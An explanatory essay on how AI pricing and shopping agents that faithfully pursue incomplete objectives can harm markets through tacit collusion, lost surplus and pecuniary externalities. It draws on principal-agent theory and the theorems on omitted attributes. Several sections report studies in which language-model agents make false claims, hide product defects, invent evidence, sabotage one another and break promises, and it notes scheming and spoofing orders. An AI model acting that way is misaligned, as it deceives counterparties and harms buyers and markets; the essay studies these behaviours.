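# How AI agents that faithfully pursue misspecified objectives can harm markets

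## Markets in which software agents buy and sell

In commerce, a software agent is a program that sets prices, places orders or makes purchases for a person or firm without a human approving each step. Online shops have used simple agents for years, and financial exchanges routinely take orders from them. Newer agents run on large language models and can take instructions in plain English, search the web, negotiate by message and pay. Economists mostly analyse these programs with ideas they developed for brokers, employees and estate agents, because in each case someone hands a task to another party, and the result depends on that party's skill and on how well the instructions cover what matters.

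### One delegated purchase

Suppose a café owner needs a new dishwasher. She tells a shopping assistant on her phone to find the cheapest machine that fits under her counter, costs no more than £800 and will arrive by Friday. The assistant searches several dozen shops, checks the measurements, orders a machine for £650 and pays with her card.

The café owner is the *principal*, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. The assistant is the *agent*, and the shop is the *counterparty*, the party on the other side of a deal from the principal. Her instruction is the *specified objective*, the goal the agent is actually given. A specified objective can also be a number. A program that sets the shop's prices, for example, might be given only the profit from the last hour's sales. If the shop uses such a program, the shop is also a principal, and the sale takes place between two programs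 acting for different principals. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, uses the word principal just as broadly, for both the shopper who sends out an assistant and the platform that deploys agents to deal with shoppers.

In their account, people delegate because the agent's time costs less than their own, because the agent is better at the job, or because they don't want to reveal who is buying. Delegating may be worthwhile even if the agent chooses less well, since a buyer may accept a slightly worse dishwasher in exchange for a free afternoon. An objective is misspecified when it leaves out something that matters, as the café owner's instruction left out noise, repairs and returns.

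### What people rely on a market to do

Without the assistant, the café owner would have spent that afternoon finding shops, comparing prices and reading warranty terms. Economists call the costs of using a market *transaction costs*, and Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that they strongly influence how people organise firms. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to cut these costs sharply, since software could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost per deal. How much this helps depends on whether the market still does what people need it to do.

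One job for software agents is matching buyers with sellers. Companies such as Airbnb (rooms) and Upwork (freelance work) exist largely because matching is hard. An agent can go through thousands of options, whereas a person stops after a handful.

Markets also form prices that carry information, an idea associated with Friedrich Hayek. If a flood shuts a factory that makes dishwasher pumps, the price of dishwashers goes up, and café owners who can wait another year to buy one do so, though they have never heard of the flood. When software does the buying, its choices will never match its principal's preferences exactly. Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that prices still carry information despite these errors if each buyer is too small to move the market and the errors are independent of one another and average out to zero. If many agents lean towards the same marketplace,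 or a third party manipulates their choices, prices may stop reflecting what people want. Independence seems the condition least likely to hold, because many shoppers may end up using the same few models.

Markets also need to be safe enough for strangers to trade. The café owner has never met the shopkeeper, but she pays because her card company will refund her if nothing arrives, earlier customers left reviews, and a court would enforce the sale. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could make it cheaper to verify identities and enforce contracts. But they don't think a better market is guaranteed, because agents may also cause congestion and make prices more confusing. Each person can have good reason to use an agent even when the combined result is worse than it could have been.

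### Three kinds of agent

A *fixed-rule program* follows if-then instructions that a person wrote. It does not learn, so its rules change only when a person edits them. *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), a discussion paper from Canada's Competition Bureau, gives the example of a music memorabilia seller whose program raises the price once the number of buyers passes a threshold.

Such programs can still be hard to predict. Small sellers on Amazon and similar platforms set their pricing rules on a dashboard. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a simplified version of one of these dashboards. A seller picks a starting price, then one rule for periods when her offer holds the "Buy Box" (the slot where the platform displays only the cheapest offer) and another for periods when it doesn't. A rule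 might be "keep the same price" or "go one below the other seller". She also chooses what happens when a rule would push the price outside the allowed range. Even with only nine possible prices, this dashboard allows 67,068 distinct strategies.

A *reinforcement learner* starts with a reward, usually a number such as profit, but no rules for earning it. The program tries a price, records the profit, and gradually shifts towards prices that earned more in similar conditions, while still occasionally trying others. Nobody programs the resulting strategy, and the Canadian paper warns that people may find it hard to understand.

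A *language-model agent* makes its decisions with a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next word in a text and then tune for particular behaviour. Other software connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. The user states the objective in ordinary language, and it can be very open-ended. Hadfield and Koh cite a proposed instruction to make a million dollars on a retail platform within a few months, starting with 100,000 dollars. The agent's behaviour depends on the request, its training, and background instructions from the developer, which the user generally doesn't see.

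In practice, some systems combine these kinds of agents. For example, a language model can choose the rules for a fixed-rule program, and some repricing tools already offer sellers a model's advice.

### Where the agents work in 2026

*This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) reports a Bank of England survey that asked more than 1,600 firms about their pricing methods over the three months to January 2026. Of these firms, 21% used market-responsive pricing, in which algorithms adjust prices using data on demand, capacity or competitors' prices, and the firms expected that share to reach 31% within a year. The category appears to include both simple programs that track a rival's prices and systems that learn, so the 21% does not measure how many firms use reinforcement learning.

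About 15% of British hotel room rates changed at least once a month in 2005, and roughly 80% do now. Yet hotel prices have risen since 2005 about as much as those of services whose prices change less often, so frequent repricing is not in itself evidence of higher prices.

Canada's Competition Bureau (2026) names hospitality, concert tickets and ridesharing as sectors where algorithms guide prices. Its earlier discussion paper counted more than 60 companies that sell pricing software or related services in the country. Figures for online retail are rougher. Hillenbrand and colleagues cite a 2017 European Commission finding that a majority of online firms tracked competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those used pricing software. They also say that rule-based tools remain far more common in e-commerce than reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce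 Platforms* (2025) estimates that about 31% of sellers in the average product category on one platform use algorithms. It infers that a seller uses one if the correlation between her prices and competitors' prices exceeds 0.3. The prices of sellers who share a wholesaler would also tend to move together, so the estimate could easily be too high.

Trading in financial markets has depended on software for decades. A broker's fixed-rule program splits a large order into small pieces and sends them out on a schedule, so that the order does not push the price against the client. Some banks have trained reinforcement learning agents to choose the timing and size of the pieces. Other programs offer to buy and sell all day and earn the gap between their buying and selling prices.

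Software has made less progress in buying than in selling. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) describes the 2026 holiday season as the first with widely available assistants, such as Meta's Muse, that can look for a deal and complete the purchase. Some retailers, including Amazon, have blocked these assistants. According to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026), a consumer survey by Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, found that 31% of consumers had tried a personal agent but only 8% had let AI buy something for them. Most of the rest use the software to research prices and find coupon codes, then buy the item themselves.

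Some published figures are much higher than that 8%. Salesforce forecast that AI and agents would influence 75.8 billion dollars of online sales worldwide in the week around Black Friday 2026, or 21% of the total. The forecast combines Salesforce's own data, other firms' data and assumptions about the market, and an agent can "influence" a sale without buying anything. When Salesforce made a similar claim a year earlier, TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* (2025) found little outside data to support it.

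Traffic counts are firmer, but they differ by source. Adobe, which measures visits to American retail sites, found that visits from AI tools on Black Friday had doubled in a year, and that these visitors were 68% more likely to buy than visitors from channels such as social media and paid search. Salesforce put the growth in American AI traffic at 67%, according to KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. etailment's *US-Black-Friday* (2026), which reports the Adobe figures, cautions that much of this analysis comes from firms with AI products to sell. People who arrive from an assistant may also have already decided to buy. The 8% is probably the figure to rely on, since a vendor of shopping agents has no obvious reason to understate it.

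Shahidi and colleagues offer a plausible reason why sellers are so far ahead of buyers. They expect agents to spread fastest where the principal's wishes are simple to state, and they compare people selling a house with people buying one. The seller wants a high price and a quick sale. The buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout, the street and many other things, and has trouble putting them all into an instruction. A shop that wants profit can state its wish as a single number. Lack of trust and the retailers' blocks must also account for some of the gap. Purchasing by companies could move sooner than purchasing by households. Shahidi and colleagues forecast that it is likely to be among the early markets because evaluating suppliers takes so much effort.

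### Surplus, monopoly and Bertrand competition

The dishwasher was worth £800 to the café owner. If the shop paid £500 for it, the sale creates a *surplus* of £300, the good's value to the buyer minus its cost to the seller. At a price of £650, each side gets £150. At £750, the shop gets £250 and the café owner gets £50, so the total is still £300. At £850, she doesn't buy, and there is no surplus.

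A market with many buyers works the same way. Suppose the number of units buyers want is 10 minus the price, and each unit costs sellers 2. At a price of 2, buyers take 8 units. The buyer who values a unit most values it at almost 10 and so gains nearly 8, the one who values it least gains almost nothing, and the average gain is 4. The total gain is therefore 8 times 4, or 32, and it all goes to buyers because sellers only cover their costs.

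If one firm controls the market instead, its profit is (price − 2) × (10 − price), which is largest at a price of 6, the *monopoly price*. The firm then sells 4 units and earns 4 on each, for a profit of 16. Buyers' gains fall to 8.

| Price | Units sold | Buyers' gain | Sellers' profit | Total surplus | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 30 | 2 |
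| 6 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Buyers are 24 worse off at the monopoly price of 6 than at a price of 2. Sellers gain 16 of that, and the other 8 is lost because four sales no longer happen. Those four buyers would have paid more than the unit cost but less than 6. This lost value grows faster than the price. Raising the price from 2 to 4 destroys 2, and raising it from 4 to 6 destroys another 6.

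Competition from other sellers normally keeps the price near 2. In *Bertrand competition*, sellers set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose two sellers with identical goods both charge 6 and share the 4 units, for a profit of 8 each. If one cuts her price to 5.99, she takes every customer and earns just under 16. Her rival now earns nothing and has a reason to charge 5.98. The same reasoning applies at each lower price until both charge 2, below which they would sell at a loss. The *competitive benchmark*, the price expected if each seller best responds to the others in a single round, is therefore 2. Where goods differ, as different brands of dishwasher do, a penny cut doesn't win every customer, and the benchmark is somewhat above cost.

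The Buy Box comes close to Bertrand's setting because the cheapest offer is displayed and gets most of the sales. Hillenbrand and colleagues model it with two sellers, whole-number prices from 2 to 10, no production costs and a buyer who takes one unit each period whatever the price. The competitive price is again 2. But the sellers commit to pricing rules that react to each other over 50 periods. With so many periods, any steady price from 2 to 10 can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither seller would earn more by switching to different rules. Such repeated play allows tacit collusion, in which prices stay above the competitive benchmark without any agreement. In this model, a high price only moves money from buyer to seller. With the demand in the table, where buyers drop out as the price rises, a high price also destroys surplus. In that market, a pricing program rewarded for joint profit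 scores 0 at a price of 2 and 16 at a price of 6, and its score omits the 8 of surplus lost at the higher price.

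## Faithful pursuit of a misspecified objective

A *faithful agent* pursues its specified objective and has no hidden goal. Three functions help show when such an agent does harm and to whom. Each assigns a number to every outcome the agent could bring about. *S* is the agent's score on its specified objective. *V* is the worth of the outcome to the principal, counting everything she cares about. *W* is the worth of the outcome to everyone affected, including customers, suppliers and rivals.

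### Two gaps

Suppose two shops share the pricing program described earlier, whose score *S* is their joint profit. At the monopoly price of 6, *S* is 16 higher than under competition. If the owners care only about money, *V* is also 16 higher, but *W*, measured as total surplus, is 8 lower.

If a court fines the shops 20 for fixing prices, *V* at a price of 6 falls to −4, worse than the 0 the owners would have had by competing. *S* is still 16 because the score doesn't include fines, so the program keeps charging 6.

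The difference between *S* and *V* can be called the *private gap*. It exists when the objective omits something the principal values, such as staying within the law or keeping a good name. The difference between *V* and *W* is the *social gap*. It exists when the principal's wishes omit other people, even if the objective matches those wishes. Without the fine, the shops' program does harm only through the social gap. The fine adds a private gap, because the owners now pay for a loss that previously fell only on buyers.

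*W* is harder to specify than *V*. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites a classic result in economics that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on each person's view of her own good. Someone also has to judge how much each person's gains count. Using total surplus involves such a judgement, because it counts a pound equally whoever holds it.

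### Misspecification or self-interest?

People disagree about whether the social gap is a fault in the objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include "others affected by the agent's behavior" among the people whose values a reward ought to reflect, so by their standard the shops' program has a misspecified objective even if no court ever hears of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, measure misalignment against the utility of a single principal, and by that standard the program is not misaligned. Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both papers, so the usage is evidently not settled. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the standard case as a mismatch with what people loosely call "our values", and much of the dispute is about whom "our" includes.

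The argument for the narrow usage of "misspecified" is that a shopkeeper who raises her prices by hand is looking after her own interests, and it would be odd to say she had misspecified anything, even if she delegated the pricing to software. The word also suggests a drafting error that a more careful principal would fix, but the owners got exactly what they wanted.

The argument for the broad usage starts from why societies tolerate profit-seeking. If markets are complete and perfectly competitive, self-interested trade leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a form of alignment. Profit is a workable proxy for what a market should do for people only while these conditions hold, and an agent that ends competition removes one of them.

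The choice of word probably matters less than who has a reason to correct the objective. A principal who loses through a private gap will rewrite the instruction once she notices. But she gains from a social gap, so pressure to correct it has to come from customers, the marketplace operator or the law. So it is clearer to say for whom an objective is misspecified. The shops' score is misspecified for their buyers and, after the fine, for the shops' owners too.

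### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Careful drafting doesn't close either gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an agent's reward to a contract with an employee or supplier. A *complete contingent contract* would specify the reward for every action in every possible state of the world, and in practice nobody can write one. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

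Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. Reward designers face much the same limits. They miss side effects, they run out of engineering time, and there are some goals nobody knows how to teach a system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

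If a principal can measure only part of a job, a strong reward for that part draws effort away from the rest. For example, a garage may pay mechanics for each completed repair because repairs are easier to measure than honest diagnosis. The mechanics then start telling customers that they need unnecessary repairs. The best contract may therefore put a weaker reward on the measurable part. A shop makes the same mistake as the garage if it rewards its pricing program for the last hour's profit, which is easy to measure but only part of what the shop wants.

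People get by with incomplete contracts because much of a contract is unwritten. In another of their examples, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward includes no penalty for breaking vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract was worded the same way would walk around it. She knows she might have to pay for the vase or lose her job, and she would be ashamed of breaking it. Law and custom have added a term to her contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI agents will need some comparable access to outside norms.

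Language models have become partly able to infer such norms since 2018, because the text they learn from is full of them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of the instruction "buy me new shoes", which carries unstated limits on size, budget and delivery time. Any reasonable shopper would infer these limits, but agents may still read the instruction literally. Even an agent that infers them all has mainly closed the private gap between what the user said and what the user wants. The mover also faces a penalty if she breaks the vase, whereas an agent faces one only if somebody has built it into the score.

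### What happens to the part left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model how much harm an agent can do when its objective omits things its principal values. The principal values *L* attributes of the world, but the agent's objective, the *proxy*, includes only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). Raising any attribute uses up a limited resource, and each attribute has a minimum value. The agent maximizes the proxy.

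Their first theorem is that if this process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the agent could score higher by lowering it slightly and spending the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled. The agent would do this even without ill will towards the omitted attributes, because it has a use for the resource.

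For example, suppose a shop's agent divides a budget of 10 between advertising and after-sales service. The owner values each at the square root of the amount spent on it, but the agent is scored only on advertising. An even split would be worth √5 + √5 = 4.47 to the owner. The agent instead spends everything on advertising, which is worth √10 = 3.16 to her. The last column of the table shows her total if she instead values each at the natural logarithm of the amount spent.

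| Advertising | Service | Agent's score (root) | Owner's value (root) | Owner's value (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 | 3.18 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.15 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | falls without limit |

In the square-root case, moving the first unit from service to advertising reduces the owner's payoff by only 0.02, while moving the last reduces it by 0.84. An agent that optimises only partway is therefore nearly harmless here. Even an agent that moves every unit can't cause her a loss greater than 1.31, because the value of service can't fall below zero. With logarithms, the loss has no limit, which would suit something the shop can't survive without, such as its licence to trade.

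Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem says when the loss has no limit. Pick any level of utility, however low. Optimising any proxy that omits something will eventually push the principal below that level, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every utility level, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least that much is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. One set of sufficient conditions is that:

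- the utility gained per unit of resource never rises as an attribute grows, and shrinks towards zero;
- utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
- raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource per unit.

Whether the agent helps the owner also depends on where she starts. Suppose she had been spending only 2 on each good and leaving 6 idle. With square roots, she starts at 2.83, and even the agent that ignores service raises her to 3.16. With logarithms, she starts at 1.39, and the same agent ruins her. An incomplete objective can therefore still be worth using if the things it omits can't get very bad.

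The theorems are a better guide to the direction of the harm than to its size, because many things in real markets limit how far the omitted attributes can fall. For example, a supplier can refuse to sell below cost, and a customer can go elsewhere. Real agents also don't optimise forever.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. If the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but the agent would have to protect things that nobody listed. The principal can instead keep revising the proxy to include whatever she currently cares about most. An owner who starts with 8 on advertising and 2 on service would tell the agent to raise service, then stop it at 5. This guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how fast she reacts. Those conditions are hard to meet for software that reprices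 all day.

She also has to want to revise the proxy. If the second good were a supplier's income instead of her own after-sales service, the arithmetic would be the same, but she would prefer 3.16 to 2.24 and would leave the proxy unchanged.

### Hidden goals, faults and lies

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, define scheming as language-model agents "secretly pursuing covert goals". Scheming causes *agency loss*, a gap between the outcome the principal intended and the one she gets. A faithful agent with an incomplete objective causes agency loss too, so the principal can't tell from the loss alone which kind of agent she has. Correcting the objective would help her tell them apart. If the two shops add fines to the score, a faithful program lowers its price, while a scheming one might look for a way around the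 change. The faithful program has no covert goals, so monitoring for them would find nothing.

A software fault stops a program from pursuing *S*. If a misplaced decimal point makes a program sell a £650 dishwasher for £6.50, the program does worse even as measured by *S*. By contrast, the program that carried out a very large sell order in American futures in May 2010 followed its instruction, which set a pace of selling but no minimum price.

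An agent can serve its principal faithfully while deceiving everyone else. Deception means deliberately causing another party to hold a false belief in order to gain by it, and intent is hard to establish in software. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) classified 2,583 emails between language models running rival businesses in a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, and labelled 12.6% as misaligned. About 65% of those contained a false factual claim, which the researchers could check against the simulator's records. Of 131 such emails that came with a record of the model's reasoning, none confirmed an intent to mislead. The reasoning records were summaries, so they may have left out some intent, but some of the false claims may also have been mistakes.

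A more practical test is whether an action would still be profitable if it left nobody with a false belief. This test can't distinguish a lie from a mistake that happened to be profitable, but it classifies most of the difficult cases.

Suppose the café owner's assistant tells a shop that she can pay at most £600, when her limit is £800. This is deception, because it works only if the shop believes the false limit, though human negotiators often do the same. If the assistant instead offered £600 and declined to name her limit, it would be bargaining hard without misleading the shop. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that bargaining agents used strategic deception, and warns of the same risk wherever developers train agents to maximise financial gain.

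Silence about a defect is harder to classify. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), every model that played the seller withheld a known transmission fault when disclosing it threatened its negotiating objective. The study counts this as deception, which seems right, because the price depends on the buyer's belief that the transmission works. Leaving the fault out of the listing is not deception if the agent has no record of it.

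An agent might promise a supplier a repeat order, mean it, and then find a cheaper supplier a month later. The supplier was not misled about the agent's plans at the time of the promise. If the agent's score doesn't reward keeping promises, breaking this one is faithful pursuit of the objective. Such promises may be unreliable. Li and colleagues found that models carried out only 31.5% of the transfers of money or goods they promised in neutral emails, compared with 56.9% of those they promised in misaligned emails. A principal who knows that her agent often breaks its promises and lets it keep making them is misleading people.

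An agent that maximises profit may ignore a customer's refund request. This harms the customer without deceiving her, because she knows she hasn't been paid. The agent is faithfully pursuing its objective, but it also harms its owner if the owner cares about the law or their reputation. If the agent instead tells the customer that the refund is on its way but never sends it, it has lied.

Matching a competitor's price in public is the clearest case of harm without deception. Anthropic placed several agents with identical costs in a pricing game and removed every direct channel between them. The agents still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board, where each price was a real offer. Li and colleagues treat a seller matching a price on its own initiative as ordinary competition, so they never flag it.

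A fake order clearly works by deceiving other traders. A trading program places a large buy order that it will cancel before anyone can fill it. Others take the order for real demand and bid the price up, and the program sells to them. The order would be pointless without that false belief, even if the program were a reinforcement learner that found the trick by trial and error and had nothing one would call an intention.

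### Does strong optimisation stay honest?

The argument so far assumes that an agent can push hard on its score and still tell the truth. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), named for competitive success at the cost of alignment, is the best-known evidence against that assumption. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write pairs of sales pitches for products from Amazon's electronics category. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches, and El and Zou trained each model on the winners. In one version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked new pitches against the product descriptions. Although the models had instructions to stay truthful throughout, one trained model, for instance, advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the description didn't mention silicone.

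After training on comments, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained model about 56% of the time, and misrepresentation rose by 14%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. El and Zou ran the check three times, and the entire rise comes from a single run. The untrained model scored 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54%, and the trained model scored 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54%.

With a second simulated audience, the results are firmer for Llama, whose rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% and was higher in every run. Qwen's rate barely changed. The effect in sales is therefore small and depends on the model and the audience. In election messages, populist rhetoric rose again with the second audience, but disinformation did not rise on average.

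In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen models to play prosecutors in historical London trials. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented facts were easy to spot. The reward was almost entirely the shift in a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. With a stubborn juror, 100 training steps raised the smaller model's average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale of 0 to 1, and its invented claims from about one per case to more than six. Training also increased invented claims when the models had to persuade a buyer to view a house, a task they had not trained on.

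This experiment differs from El and Zou's in both task and training method, so it isn't a replication. The same model also played the juror and counted the inventions. Some of the inventions weren't deception, because the prosecutor models often classified their own invented claims as true when Wei and colleagues tested them. Training made these classifications less accurate. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in deception after 50 steps of similar training, though a longer run might have produced one.

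Agents can also deceive without extra training. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting instructions to rewrite a shared program, each in a different language. The copies sabotaged one another and disguised their own software as a rival's. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents had deception rates above 84% even when their instructions didn't mention deception. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) summarises a recurring finding that marketplace agents' behaviour degrades once payoff and honesty diverge.

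Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem gives reason to expect this. An objective can omit truthfulness like any other attribute, and a thorough agent will then give up truthfulness where lying raises its score. Including truthfulness in the score helps. When Wei and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each misaligned tactic, the models used less than half as many, but their persuasiveness improved less.

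Honest harm is therefore a kind of conduct rather than a kind of agent, since the same agent can match a price fairly and later make up a product feature. The category applies most clearly to agents that can only post prices at which they will really trade, because they cannot make false statements. It applies much less clearly to agents that write messages, so someone who finds such an agent doing honest harm should probably check for lies as well. Penalising lies would not prevent the harm in the example of the two shops, because their program never makes a false statement and would pass any test of honesty whether it charged 6 or 2.

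## When losses to counterparties become harm to a market

When a shop's agent sells the café owner a dishwasher for £750 instead of £650, the shop gains £100 at the café owner's expense and the total surplus is unchanged. Markets set buyers against sellers by design, and an agent that gets its principal a better price is doing its job. To show that honest agents harm markets, we therefore have to find a loss that isn't also somebody's gain.

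### Transfers and losses

*An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (Heath, 2007) offers the best defence of hard dealing. Sellers who undercut each other end up poorer, and competition law stops them from agreeing not to. Heath compares them to runners who all have to train once one of them does, though after months of effort the most talented still wins. Society tolerates these contests because outsiders benefit. Spectators get a better race. In markets, buyers get lower prices, more of the worthwhile trades take place, and everyone can tell from prices how scarce things are.

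This defence has a built-in limit. Taking steroids also helps athletes win and forces rivals to do the same, but it ruins their health. Heath concludes that rules keep a contest healthy, whatever the competitors intend. That conclusion suits software, whose intentions are hard to establish. An agent can ignore the other side's interests as long as its conduct still produces the benefits that lead people to tolerate markets.

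Market-level harm is therefore a loss in what a market does for its participants as a whole, beyond a transfer from one party to another. It comes in four kinds:

- lost surplus, when worthwhile trades fail or goods go to people who value them less;
- lost information, when prices track less closely what people want or know;
- lost stability, when prices swing or trading stops for reasons unrelated to what the goods are worth;
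- lost participation, when people who would gain from trading stay away.

Harm to a market has to be measured against an achievable alternative, because every real market would count as harmed if compared with one in which everyone knew what everyone else was thinking.

Some terrible losses fall outside the definition. Endörfer and Larue (2024), in *What’s the Point of Efficiency?*, imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings. Shoppers switch to fashionable blue apples, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann starves. Both before and after the change, no rearrangement would help one person without hurting another, so the market has not failed. They use the case to argue that efficiency can't be the whole of business ethics, which seems right. If an agent ruins a supplier by moving its orders to a cheaper one, the ruined supplier may deserve help even though the market has lost nothing.

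### A worthwhile trade that fails

Suppose a good costs a seller 60, and a buyer values it at either 100 or 70, with equal chance. The seller's agent can't tell which, and its only instruction is to maximise profit. It posts one firm price of 100, because that earns more on average. Only half the buyers accept, but each sale earns 40, which averages 20 per buyer. If the agent asked 70, everyone would buy, but the seller would earn only 10 per buyer.

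Every trade is worth making, because even the buyers who value the good at only 70 value it at more than it costs. The available surplus averages 25, which is half of 40 plus half of 10. Raising the price from 70 to 100 makes half the trades fail and reduces the average surplus to 20. Buyers lose 15 on average, of which 10 is a transfer to the seller. The other 5 goes to nobody and is the harm to the market. The agent caused this harm without lying, since it offered a real good at a price it would honour, and the buyers who declined were not mistaken about anything.

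The size of the loss depends on how many buyers are of each sort:

| Share of buyers at 100 | Profit if asking 70 | Profit if asking 100 | Agent asks | Surplus available | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 8 | 70 | 16 | 0 |
| 30% | 10 | 12 | 100 | 19 | 7 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 100 | 25 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 36 | 100 | 37 | 1 |

The worst case occurs when high-value buyers are just common enough to be worth holding out for. When they make up slightly more than 25% of buyers, the agent destroys about 43% of the surplus.

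The agent could ask 100 first and drop to 70 after a refusal, but this works only if buyers don't expect it. A buyer who values the good at 100 and expects the second offer will refuse the first and save 30. As Heath points out, a take-it-or-leave-it offer works only if the buyer believes it is final. The seller therefore does best with an agent that never lowers its price after a refusal, and software can probably stick to that policy longer than most shopkeepers can.

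Better information would also eliminate the loss, though buyers might not welcome the result. An agent that could tell the buyers apart would charge one 100 and the other 70. Every trade would happen, and the seller would keep all 25. A second seller with the same costs would help buyers far more, because competition would push the price towards 60.

### Effects that work through prices

A *pecuniary externality* is an effect on other people that works only through prices. If a café chain's agents order 500 dishwashers and push the price up by £5, every other buyer pays £5 more. Pollution is not a pecuniary externality, because a factory's smoke reaches its neighbours whatever happens to prices.

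*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) gives two reasons why pecuniary externalities normally leave total surplus unchanged. One person receives whatever another pays, so the direct gains and losses cancel. People also change what they buy and make, but if prices reflect true costs, the trades that a small price change discourages were barely worth making, so losing them has little effect on surplus.

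In the earlier market, the number of units buyers want is 10 minus the price, and each unit costs 2 to produce. Raising the price from 2 to 2.10 reduces sales by a tenth of a unit and destroys 0.005 of surplus. Raising it from the monopoly price of 6 to 6.10 reduces sales by the same amount, but buyers valued those purchases at about 6.05 per unit, 4.05 above cost. The loss is therefore 0.405, or 81 times as much. Even small price changes matter at the monopoly price because market power has already raised the price well above cost.

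Greenwald and Stiglitz show that private information and missing markets have similar consequences. Since practically every economy has both, they conclude that some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off.

When only sellers know the quality of their goods, bargaining down the price can harm the market. Suppose ten used dishwashers are for sale and six are good, but buyers can't tell which. Owners of good machines won't sell below £200, and buyers value those machines at £260. Owners of poor machines won't sell below £100, and buyers value those at £130. An average machine is worth £208 to a buyer, so at a price of £205 all ten sell, for a total surplus of £480. Now suppose shopping agents told to pay as little as possible bargain the price down to £195. The six good machines leave the market, buyers realise that only poor ones remain, and the surplus falls to £120. In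 Greenwald and Stiglitz's model, average quality affects other buyers much as pollution would, and any small tax that raises average quality is beneficial.

The missing markets that matter most are often markets for insurance. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, describe a case with two groups of producers, each making one good, and two equally likely kinds of year. Each group is more productive in a different kind of year, and nobody can buy insurance, so producers protect themselves by putting some of their effort into their bad year. If everyone did less of this, each group's good would be cheaper when the other group was poor, and the lower price would partly replace the missing insurance. But no single producer can move the price, so none has a reason to protect itself less.

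When both groups shift together, expected utility rises from 1.2091 to 1.2106 for each, or about 0.1%. The gain is tiny, but the loss it removes involves no lies, monopoly or mistakes by anyone. In a second example, everyone gains by playing safer instead.

These exceptions correspond to the conditions of the first welfare theorem, which formalizes the earlier claim about complete and perfectly competitive markets. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the theorem for economies where software chooses on people's behalf. One condition it adds is that the principal must pay, from their own budget, for any gap between the agent's objective and the principal's welfare. If the café owner's assistant buys her a noisy machine, she bears the loss herself. The agents that haggled over used dishwashers seem to fail this condition, because much of the loss from their crude instruction falls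 on other buyers and on the owners of good machines. When one agent delegates to another, the final gap is the sum of the gaps from each step.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for expecting market-level harm from faithful agents can be set out in four lines:

1. The agent's objective omits counterparties.
2. The agent is strong enough, or common enough, to move prices or terms.
3. Exit, entry, reputation and law do not correct the result.
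4. So surplus, information, stability or participation falls.

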